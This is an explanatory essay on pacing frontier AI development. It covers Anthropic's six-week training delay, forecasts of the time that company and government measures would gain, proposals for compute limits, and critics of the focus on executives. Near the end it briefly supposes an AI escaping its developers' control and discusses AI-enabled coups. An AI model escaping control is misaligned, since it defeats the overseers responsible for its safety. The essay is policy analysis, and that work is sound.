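The companies were slower to act. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (2026), the LessWrong user rahulxyz complained on 28 September that companies had gone on to release models that seemed to beat their previous results. He pointed out that the same executives had signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then sped up. The next day, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) noted in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits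 to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called earlier temporary slowdowns a good first step, but he told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not decisions that companies make one at a time. The person who orders a voluntary pause can end it when they no longer think it wise.

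### What a six-week delay achieved

Amodei made a decision of that kind in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft before it began. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

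The AI Futures Project estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model gave a median delay of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research, so its researchers can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts.

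Another of Amodei's promises should have more effect if Anthropic keeps it. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Each wait delays the point at which one generation of AI can speed up work on the next. If the rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

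Even two or three extra days may be worth having. At the rate of safety progress in Gan's main scenario, two and a half days would lower a 75% risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save about 40 million lives on average. The rate is only an assumption, but the example shows how a person who controls a tiny share of the total risk can still have more influence over human lives than almost anyone in history.

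The figure of two to three days also leaves out the improvements in security and alignment that Anthropic said the delay was for. Better security could stop another country from stealing a dangerous model, and better alignment could make the next model safer whenever it arrives. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay improves either. One reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

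### What a joint or government decision would change

A government could slow every company in its country at once, which would remove much of the fear that a less careful domestic rival will take the lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the American government could do this now with little preparation. The simplest method is to order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training better models.

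A milder rule would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies might disguise ordinary research as safety research, so they would have to publish the code and results of most work done with the 25%. Any company that cheated would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use. Alternatively, the government could ban companies from using newer models, perhaps those less than nine months old, in AI research.

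Amodei wants a law that imposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The table compares how much time these steps might gain, using the AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Step | Who has to act | Time it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | One company | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | One company | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
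| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | The US government | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Complete halt in the United States | The US government | About a year before China catches up |
| International agreement | At least the United States and China | Years, possibly decades |

The last two rows measure the time available for a slowdown, not the delay from a particular rule. They are rougher than the others, but the direction is clear. China is perhaps four to eight months behind, but the AI Futures Project expects it would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models.

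How much of this is necessary depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei mentions international coordination but seems to think careful choices at home can make the risk very small. Lifland and his colleagues believe solving the problem would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. They want a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

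Companies might also agree among themselves. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies limit how far superintelligence may advance and put safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a pact could work if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. It would be fragile, because any company could start racing again and the rest would probably follow.

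Individuals would still matter if governments made the decision. A president who can block an AI model can also use that power to reward friendly companies, and nonplus estimates that an alliance between a head of government and an AI company is one of the two most likely routes to extreme power. The AI Futures Project prefers fixed limits on computing power partly because they apply to every company equally, while a regulator's judgement about which systems are too risky is easier to manipulate. Any agreement with China would also need the consent of its autocratic leader, and Jones and Olken's study found that such leaders made a measurable difference. On this evidence, two heads of state may have the most influence over the pace of AI.

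### Critics who reject the focus on individuals

Some critics think the whole discussion has accepted the AI industry's own story. The claim that a dozen executives hold humanity's fate in their hands flatters those executives. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that talk of an all-powerful machine gives authority over the future to the companies that promise to build it, and distracts from the harm existing systems do. The science writer Philip Ball also objects to taking the industry's account of itself at face value.

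The criticism explains some of what happened in September 2026. Executives told the world that they were building something dangerous enough to require outside control, and were then left largely to supervise themselves. But their warning could be true even if it serves their interests. Coxon gave up a job in the industry to give a similar warning, and many people who fear extinction want governments to ban the product. If a few executives have dangerous amounts of power, that is a reason to take some of it away, a conclusion O'Sullivan should welcome.

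Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to train its doctors, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If that pattern holds, thousands of managers, regulators and professional bodies will together matter more than the head of any AI company. Kapoor and colleagues therefore urge institutional reform, and call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks.

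Kapoor and colleagues' argument works best for dangers that arrive as AI spreads through the economy. It is weaker for what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. An AI that escaped its developers' control would not have to wait for them either. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

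Institutions and individuals are harder to separate in the case of coups. A would-be dictator cannot use loyal AI soldiers until an army has bought them, and armies are slow, wary buyers bound by procurement rules. Forethought proposes buying from several suppliers and limiting how many military systems one person can command, which would make use of that slowness. These measures would have to be in force before the systems arrive, so the politicians and generals now in office would have to accept limits on themselves.
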